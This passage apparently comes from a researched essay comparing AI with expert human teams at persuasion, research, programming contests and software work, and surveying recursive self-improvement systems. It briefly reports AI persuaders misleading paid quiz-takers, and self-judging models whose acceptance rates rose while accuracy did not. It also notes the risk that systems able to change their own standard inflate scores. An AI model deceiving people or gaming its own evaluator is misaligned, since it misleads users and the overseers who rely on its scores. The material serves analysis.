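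When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

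This suggests that a team might do much better than one debater. Five or six people each typing part of a message could match the AI's 294 words, though they would still take a minute and a half. With a library of prepared answers, they could reply faster. Debaters in the experiment couldn't do this because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. They also couldn't type while waiting for a reply.

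In the final study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of these effects had faded when the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

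An AI can be well ahead of people at changing a listener's mind in private but only roughly level with them at winning a debate before judges. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model took part in formal debates against human experts, and five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It generally did better than people on clarity and confidence but only equally well on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality.

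The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are strong evidence that AI can outperform trained individuals at persuasion by text. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing your mind about a policy or giving a few pence to a charity you approve of isn't necessarily against your interest. In a closer test, researchers paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for wrong ones. An AI misled people more successfully than human persuaders did, but those persuaders were ordinary paid participants. The part of the prediction about teams remains untested.

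### Research without a set question

Someone given a conjecture or a forecasting question knows exactly what to answer. Much research begins earlier, when someone has to decide what is worth asking and what would count as an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark leaves this out. They cite the mathematician Litt, who finds that formulating the crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them.

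In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves and produced working code and finished experiments, but the papers' original authors judged neither result to be acceptable research. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. These judges knew the subject well, but there were only two cases, and authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach.

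AI models can sometimes do well even when the goal is unclear. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments, similar to simple video games, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People have solved every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. It also reported a score of 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

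The first figure is better for comparing models, because the others can use the same harness, while the second is better for measuring what a complete system can do. Astra scored nearly full marks with its own harness, but people can solve these puzzles without being experts, so the result is little evidence of how it compares with expert teams.

### Where people still do better

The two contests with human teams are the least favourable results for AI, but neither gave the people the conditions a strong team would want. Those at MIT had only an afternoon and lacked some of the relevant expertise. The forecasting test used the median of the professionals' forecasts, which gave the best-informed professional no more weight than the others. A team that knew which member to trust might have won more clearly, so these results probably understate what the best human team could do. The results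 on open problems in mathematics favour AI, because a machine succeeded on problems that a whole field had failed to solve.

The tasks at which AI still does worse tend to be long, have vague goals, or produce results that are hard to check. Open-ended research has all three problems, and conditional forecasts are hard to check. When results are easy to check, an AI can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. Astra proved one of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts, and Lean identified the successful one. If an agent wrote three research papers and only one was good, someone would have to read all three carefully to find it.

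Clear goals and easy checking don't guarantee that a model will succeed. The Erdős conjectures still open are as precise as the solved ones, and a computer could verify an answer to any of them. They may be too hard for today's models, or a model may find an argument but be unable to translate it into Lean within its budget. Persuasion doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, since nobody can check mid-conversation whether an argument is working, although it does have a simple score at the end, which good research lacks.

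It is harder to tell how far AI trails human experts on work that is hard to score. Mathematicians agree more readily on whether a proof is valid than on whether a research question is interesting. Researchers build most of their benchmarks from tasks they can score, so published results tend to overstate how much intellectual work AI has mastered.

Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* offers another explanation for the remaining gaps. It argues that AI is already superintelligent because it combines roughly human judgment with a computer's speed and memory. But people may already be close to the best possible at judgment and intuition, it adds, in which case AI might never get much better than us at them. Under the strict definition of outperforming, a machine would then only need to match people on those tasks, which the agents whose research the original authors rejected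 had not yet done.

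## Programming as a task and as a way to other tasks

AI systems have beaten very strong human programmers in contests since 2025, but contest problems are a small part of programming. Professional programmers also have to decide what to build, check one another's work and keep a product running for years, and there is much less evidence about how AI compares with good teams at those jobs. Programming also matters to the claim about expert teams because a machine that could write any program might be able to write a program that gave it any skill it lacked.

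### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

In the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each team of three students from one university shares one computer for five hours. ICPC ranks the teams by how many problems they solve, with no credit for partly correct answers. It breaks ties by total time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected answer to a problem that the team eventually solves.

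The 2025 finals had 12 problems and 139 teams. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. According to the OpenAI researchers whom Willison (2025) quotes, GPT-5 and an unreleased model both wrote solutions, and the unreleased model chose which to submit. The system's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and its ninth was correct on the hardest. The eight rejected answers would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's time, but penalty time only breaks ties, and no team had solved as many problems. The system could compile and run its code but had no internet access.

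Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that Google DeepMind's Gemini solved 10 problems, which would have put it second among the university teams. No university team solved one of these problems, in which the goal was to find the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts. Each duct can be partly open, so there are infinitely many settings to consider. Gemini assigned each reservoir a priority, worked out the best duct settings for given priorities, and then searched for the priorities that constrained the flow most. By the minimax theorem, this also solves the original problem.

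OpenAI's win is the clearest so far by an AI system over organized human teams at programming, but those teams were not the best possible. ICPC admits only one team per university and excludes anyone who has already competed in two World Finals. A team of three former champions in their thirties, each with their own computer, might have solved the twelfth problem.

The machine's budget is unknown as well. Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human Coders*, notes that GPT-5 wrote an unknown number of solutions for the other model to choose from. ICPC confirmed that Gemini's answers were correct, but Lin and Cheng acknowledge that it did not validate the system that produced them.

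### The 2026 AtCoder finals

Contestants at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo are stronger individually, because AtCoder invites the 12 people with the best results over a year of contests in each of two divisions. They compete alone. In 2026, OpenAI sponsored the event and entered an AI system in both divisions as an exhibition.

The algorithm division has five problems with exact answers. It lasts 420 minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

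| Problem | Points | Solved by any human finalist? | Solved by OpenAI's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | yes | yes |
| B | 900 | yes | yes |
| C | 1,500 | no | yes |
| D | 2,500 | yes | yes |
| E | 2,500 | no | yes |

The runner-up must have solved A, B and D, since no other combination without C and E adds up to 4,300. So even if we credit the finalists as one team with every problem that at least one of them solved, they still get only 4,300 points. This is much better evidence about teams than a win over 12 separate people usually is. The finalists might have solved C or E by working together, but nobody has tested that.

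The system failed several times on problem D and took about three hours to solve it. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power, and that it had no internet access. He thought that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

In the heuristic division, contestants compete for the highest score on a single open-ended problem. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) gave them two days, with a break in submissions overnight. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's model in this division. In 2026, the organizers chose a problem designed to help humans, but OpenAI's model still won by a wide margin. Psyho told Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a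 world coding competition*, 2026) that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but he stressed that this was hard to predict.

If he is right, the heuristic result is weaker evidence about teams than the algorithm result. Suppose one person would need six days to match the machine. Three people who divided the work perfectly could do it in two days, within the time limit. Real teams lose some time to coordination, so meeting the limit might take five or six people.

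Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on computing to win an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, one of the few cases in which a company has published what it spent. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, where the top human scored 498.27. The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it was built for coding competitions, so its score shows what a specialized system can do. OpenAI says that its ICPC models had no special training for that contest, which makes their result more relevant to a claim about a general system.

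### Time horizons

A contest programmer can throw the code away once the judges accept it. To study longer and more realistic work, the research organization METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time the people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

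In a simplified version of this curve, the odds of success are h/t, where h is the time horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. A model with a 16-hour horizon would have odds of 4 to 1 on a 4-hour task, so it would succeed 80% of the time. On a 64-hour task it would succeed 20% of the time. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, which may be a few minutes.

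METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By METR's later measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

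The simplified curve helps explain why. On one-hour tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 94% of the time, and one with a 32-hour horizon 97%. In 50 attempts, we would expect about three failures from the first and one or two from the second, a difference that could easily be luck. Tasks of 64 hours would separate the models better, with success rates of 20% and 33%, but METR would have to pay skilled people for more than a week to time a single attempt at one of them.

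Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show whether a machine outperforms a team, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes one person. Ten people might finish a 64-hour task in a day or two. A model that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks also does worse than a team that nearly always completes them, unless someone can easily tell the good attempts from the bad.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

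SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault or a missing feature and has to change the code. Automatic tests then check whether the change works. For a long time it was the standard measure of how well AI does practical programming.

OpenAI audited part of the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the findings. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer who had never seen the tests could have scored as little as 84%.

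The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This may have raised their scores most on the faulty problems, where passing requires knowing which of several correct solutions the tests accept. Scores could therefore overstate a model's programming ability because of memorization, or understate it because of bad tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

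### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most impressive public example of AI at large-scale programming is the translation of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and his team kept having to fix the resulting leaks and crashes. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to rewrite it in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes.

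Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to 64 instances of Claude at once worked for 11 days on rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. One instance of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but none of the translator's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the code would release a piece of memory twice, although it compiled and looked plausible.

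When Sumner started the process on all the files, it broke down within two minutes because the instances were undoing one another's changes. He had the instructions changed so that each instance could save only its own files. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process when something went wrong. He merged the new version after it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. Willison (2026) later found evidence that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was running on the Rust version.

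The speed came mostly from running many instances for long hours. If all 64 instances had run around the clock for 11 days, they would have worked about 16,900 hours in total. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. So each instance may well have achieved less per hour than an engineer would have, but the group could still finish in 11 days.

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check in Zig always runs the code inside it, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the finished product, and in one place this also removed a step that the product needed.

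In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely points out that the project depended on an engineer who knew the code very well and on extremely thorough tests. He quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds the model best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". The rewrite was such a task, because the old program already defined nearly everything the new one should do. It is strong evidence that one expert with many copies of a model can do this kind of job faster than a small team. It gives little evidence of what a model could do without the expert, or of how well this approach would work for a product that doesn't exist yet.

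### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). This suggests that writing code is not the main obstacle to producing software.

These numbers are about what we would expect if coding is one of several steps. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) while everything else takes as long as before. The total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the same people can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, they could produce only 56% more.

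The explanation may be more complicated. The 180% is the top of a range, and more activity can simply mean longer code or smaller, more frequent changes. Downloads also depend on how much software people want, and customers don't spend twice as long on their phones when a team makes twice as many apps.

Some of the work that AI hasn't sped up as much is intellectual work, so the claim about expert teams covers it. At least three parts of it have no good test against the best teams:

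- **Deciding what to build.** Contest organizers and benchmark designers do this for the contestants. A company has to find out what its customers need, often when they can't explain it themselves, and may learn only a year later whether it guessed right.
- **Reviewing.** Claude's reviewers caught real mistakes in the Bun rewrite, but no human team reviewed the same code, so we can't tell which would have caught more.
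- **Maintaining.** Good code is easy to change years later, when the requirements are different and the original authors have left. The Rust version of Bun has existed only since May 2026.

A direct test would be expensive but possible. Someone could give a machine and a strong human team identical copies of a product with real users, along with the same budget and a year to improve it. They could then compare the two versions' faults, running costs and how many users stayed. Changing the requirements without warning halfway through would test how maintainable each version was.

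### From programming to every other skill

Suppose a machine did pass all these tests and was better than every human team at programming. It might then seem to follow that it could match the teams at everything else:

1. Any skill at an intellectual task that a machine can have comes from running some program.
2. A system better than every team at producing programs could produce the program for any skill that a team could.
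3. It could therefore match the best teams at every intellectual task, by producing the right program and running it.

The first step is nearly true by definition for digital computers. The dispute with Penrose and other critics is over whether a machine can have human skills. The second step is also plausible if "better" covers every programming task. The third doesn't follow, because people can do many things that they can't program. In 1990 a good literary translator could translate a novel, but no team of programmers could write software that did it nearly as well. A machine slightly better than those programmers would have written slightly better translation software, which would still have translated worse than the human translator.

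Even under the strict definition of outperforming, a machine could outperform the best human teams at programming and still be worse than humans at other tasks. Suppose the task is to write a program that translates novels. If the best team's program scores 20 out of 100 and the machine's program scores 25, the machine has outperformed the team, but a human translator may score 90. Outperforming human teams at programming therefore guarantees that the machine can match humans only at the skills those teams could themselves put into a program.

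To cover every skill, the argument needs a much stronger premise, such as that the machine can produce any program that can be produced with the available resources. Whether such a machine would match human teams at every task then depends on what it takes to produce a program for a skill.

Building an AI model today requires more than writing code, because training sets the model's parameters. The larger model in Ginsburg's work has 550 billion parameters, which would take a person more than 17,000 years to type in at one per second. For training, Ginsburg used 22,000 selected problems and worked examples of how to reason about them. On the 2025 olympiad problems, training of this kind raised a smaller model's score from 130 to 291. A method that repeatedly generates, tests and improves solutions then raised it to 468.

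Even if we defined "programming" to include all of this, the machine would still need three things that skill at writing code doesn't provide.

The first limit is data. If doctors have described only 30 patients with a rare disease, a better programmer can't produce data on more. Simulation can sometimes replace records, as when AlphaZero played against itself, but only if the rules are known. The usual reply is that people learn from small amounts of data, so if a computer can reproduce what the brain does, a program that learns the same way must be possible, and a sufficiently good programmer might find it. This is a fair reply, but the programmer would then have to write one very ambitious program, a general learner that needs no more data than a person does, instead of thousands of separate ones.

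Training also takes computing power and time. If a task is due in 30 days and the training would take 60, a machine that knows exactly what to train still can't acquire the skill in time, and it will lose to a machine or team that already has it.

Finally, training requires a way to score success, and open-ended research has no good one. A bad test can be worse than none, because training a model on problems like the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified would penalize correct solutions and teach the model to guess which answers the tests accept.

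Some tasks, such as writing a moving wedding speech, are hard to specify completely. Programmers can instead have people rate speeches and train a model on the ratings. But 10,000 ratings at five minutes each take more than 800 hours, and the model may learn to write speeches that appeal to the raters but not to wedding guests. Since it is often easier to recognise a good speech than to write one, the model could still become better at writing speeches than its raters. It is less clear that this method works for business strategies, because raters may not recognise a good one.

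A weaker form of the argument is already correct, since a model that can program can write a small tool in the middle of another task. If asked to plan deliveries to 60 towns, it can write and run a route-finding program instead of guessing. The tool extends what the system can do without retraining the model. This helps with any task where a large part can be reduced to calculation, but it helps much less with judging whether a witness is telling the truth.

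Recent results also suggest that skill in programming contests doesn't automatically bring skill at other intellectual tasks. Minaiev compared the model that beat every AtCoder finalist to GPT-5.6. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the question behind an unpublished AI paper, its result was no more acceptable as research than Claude's. Neither model is yet better than every team at all programming, so a defender of the argument can correctly reply that its premise hasn't been met. For the same reason, victories in programming contests are not evidence for its conclusion.

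### Coder, researcher, superintelligence

Forecasters who expect AI to advance very quickly also distinguish skill at programming from skill at every intellectual task. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes milestones from the first to the second. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Milestone | Work it covers | How well it does the work |
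|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | coding for AI research | as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaper |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all the thinking in AI research | as well as the best human researcher, but much faster and cheaper |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | all the thinking in AI research | far better than the best human researcher |
| Artificial superintelligence | every cognitive task | much better than the best human at each |

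The coder and the researcher are separate because a researcher also has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. Suppose a company has the computing power to run 100 experiments a month. A superhuman coder could prepare 10,000, but someone would still have to pick the 100, and faster coding wouldn't improve that choice. If 2% of the ideas are good, choosing at random yields two successes a month, while a researcher whose choices are right 10% of the time gets ten.

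The last milestone is separate because a machine could be superb at AI research and still lack the skills to run a hospital, for example. *AI 2027* assumes that gaining such skills would take further research, but that machines this good at AI research would progress quickly enough to close the gap within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that people without AI help would need years to get from the coder to the researcher, and decades for the later steps.

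The human standard in all four rows is an individual, although a company could run many copies of the system. In a model released in December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with an "automated coder", which could take over the work of an AI project's entire coding staff. That is close to a team standard, but only for the kind of programming that AI companies do.

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year, though the authors' median estimates were somewhat later. Other forecasts vary widely, partly because they define the target differently. In July 2026 the Metaculus community's estimate was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of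 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. It defines AGI as an AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine that outperformed the best team at every intellectual task would easily meet that definition, so anyone who accepts one of these dates should expect such a machine no earlier.

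## What it means for a system to improve itself

Writers use "self-improvement" for processes ranging from a program saving notes about its mistakes to one designing the AI system that will replace it. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others mean AI that does the whole job autonomously. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky's older use of the term requires a system to improve its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

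### Five kinds of self-improvement

The processes differ in what changes, what stays fixed, and who or what judges whether the result is better.

| Kind | What changes | What usually stays fixed | Who or what judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | notes, or parameters if training continues | the learning method | users, or success at the task |
| Self-play | parameters | the learning algorithm and the rules | the rules of the game |
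| Editing the software around a model | instructions, tools, memory | the model's parameters | tests that people chose |
| Producing training data for a successor | the successor's parameters | the successor's design | an automatic checker, another model or people |
| Designing the successor | network structure, training method, chips | the goal and the budget | experiments, and the people who approve the release |

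Learning from experience doesn't always help. If a repair assistant notes that a pump failed because of the cold, when the real cause was a worn seal, the note will make its next diagnosis worse. A model that rereads its draft and corrects an error isn't learning from experience, because it improves one answer and keeps nothing for the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites evidence that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes make it worse.

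In self-play, the rules of the game provide that feedback. AlphaZero's parameters changed throughout training, but people wrote its learning algorithm, and the rules of chess determined who won each game. Researchers now also use "self-play" to describe language models that set themselves problems and try to solve them, though there may be no reliable way to check their answers.

The judge matters just as much when a model produces training data for its successor. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of hard questions correctly, and a judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. About 83% of the accepted answers will be right, so the successor can learn from much better answers than the model normally produces. If the judge is a copy of the model that shares its misconceptions and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, only about 28% of the accepted answers will be right. *Auditing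 the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a self-play study in which the model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same.

Designing a successor is the most ambitious of the five but also the least literal case of self-improvement, because the old model's parameters stay the same and the improved system is a new one.

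The survey of 1,250 papers calls improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement". It reserves "open-ended" self-improvement for systems that also change the standard or the mechanism by which they improve. Nearly all the papers are about the bounded kind. The danger of the open-ended kind is that a system that can change the standard can raise its score without becoming more capable.

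### Design, data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues sort recursive improvement by mechanism instead, and compare each mechanism with a way in which human abilities have grown.

The first mechanism is a change to the system's design, which includes its code, its training method and the chips it runs on. They compare this with genetic evolution, which is slow in humans. An AI system's design can be edited quickly and precisely, so design changes could matter far more for machines than genetic changes have for people since our species appeared.

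The second works through accumulated data, as human culture does. If an agent spends six hours working out an undocumented file format and writes a two-page description, the next hundred agents can save six hours each, without any change to their design. Proofs, software tools and simulators can save effort in the same way, and developers can also train the next model on them. AlphaZero improved through data alone. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked, trained the network on the results, then searched again with the better network.

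The third mechanism is the division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and a group can use what this frees to support more specialists. This differs from adding agents with outside resources. Genewein and colleagues say that specialization in today's groups of agents is often superficial, with one general model playing several parts, and that the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel. They leave open whether this mechanism will ever matter much for AI.

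### The Gödel machine

The most exact account of a machine that can change every part of itself is about twenty years older than most of these experiments. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It would work as follows:

1. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher alongside it.
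2. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the whole starting program, the cost of each operation and whatever they know about the surroundings. They also supply a utility function, which defines success.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, together with attempted proofs about them.
4. When it finds a proof that a rewrite meets the condition below, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace any part of the program, the proof searcher included.

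u(rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

Here u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes the reward from anything the unchanged machine might still discover. Suppose a machine does 10 jobs a day and has 100 days left, so without any rewrite it would do 1,000. Deleting the proof searcher would double its speed, for a total of 2,000. But if the searcher would otherwise find a way to do 40 jobs a day after five more days, leaving the program alone would yield 50 + 95 × 40 = 3,850 jobs, so the deletion fails the condition. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that meet the condition globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

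No part of the program is permanently protected from change. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It could also spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware, if it could prove that this would produce more utility overall.

Such proofs are rarely available. By Gödel's theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof from the machine's axioms, so the machine has to ignore them. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such cases either. His reply seems hasty, since engineers often adopt a change without proof because it worked in a trial.

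Even when a proof exists, finding it may be impractical. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and gives longer ones less time. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, the search can take roughly 10^20 times as long as running that program directly. A proof that the program writes in a microsecond could then take about three million years to find. The method is still "optimal" in the mathematical sense that the slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

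It is also hard to write axioms that imply anything useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent with a new tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse a language model trained for a different setup. Nobody knows how to derive the answer from a description of the model's billions of parameters. Proofs are easier for changes that don't affect behaviour, such as making one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast when the machine will run for a long time.

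### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which is a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
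2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. It discards agents that can no longer edit code and keeps all the others, including those that did worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were the kind a good engineer might make, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or attempting a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt.

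Keeping the weaker agents was useful, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse, and its progress soon tapered off. This second comparison suggests that better agents were also better at making improvements.

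Choosing the best of many agents by their scores also rewards luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%, but on the whole benchmark it rose by only 16.5 points. The gain was still real, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The new software also raised the SWE-bench score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%.

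The agents could not change the language model's parameters, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training programs, but they left this for later because training a model takes so much computing power. Even without such training, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents were scored on SWE-bench Verified, in which OpenAI later found tests that reject correct solutions.

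### AlphaEvolve

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits itself, AlphaEvolve edits whatever program its users give it, including some that help to train the model it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the process as a loop. Users supply a description of the problem and a first program, usually a naive one. One component puts earlier programs in a prompt, and two Gemini models, one fast and one more powerful, propose new versions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores these, and a database stores the results and determines which programs go into later prompts.

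Google has used it on its own systems, with these results:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up one important part of Gemini's training software by 23% and shortened the whole training by 1%.
- A simpler arithmetic circuit went into the design of an upcoming version of Google's AI chips.

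The saving was only 1% because that part of the software accounted for little of the training time. If "23% faster" means 23% more work per second, the part took about 19% less time, so it must originally have accounted for roughly 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. A shorter training run also doesn't make Gemini more capable unless Google uses the saved time to improve it.

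A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing its next AI chips. It also reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. These are the company's own figures, but it can measure running time on its own computers fairly easily.

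People still do much of the judging. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the evaluator for a delivery schedule doesn't account for drivers' breaks, AlphaEvolve may well find a schedule that scores highly but includes no breaks.

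### Systems that edit their own method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed procedure, written for coding, for telling an agent what to improve. It also relied on the fact that changing one's own program is a coding task. An agent that got better at the coding benchmark would therefore probably get better at changing itself, but getting better at writing poetry would not help it do so.

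Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed the fixed procedure. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that makes changes, and it can edit both parts. They ran it on coding, on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and on writing reward functions for training a simulated robot.

| System | Paper decisions, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
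|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagent clearly beat the original system, but its lead over the hand-adapted version was small enough to be due to chance. On paper decisions, the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so the progress looks larger than it was. In coding, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had.

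The researchers also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They took the change-making part from earlier runs, froze it, and gave it 50 rounds to produce agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original change-making part achieved little or nothing in 50 rounds, while the evolved one produced much better graders. It had acquired methods that are useful for almost any task, such as recording which changes had worked. The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents remained fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that they have not yet shown improvement that accelerates itself.

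*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants score. If one agent scores 40 and its descendants reach 42, while another scores 35 and its descendants reach 50, the second is the better one to build on. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, instead of between rounds.

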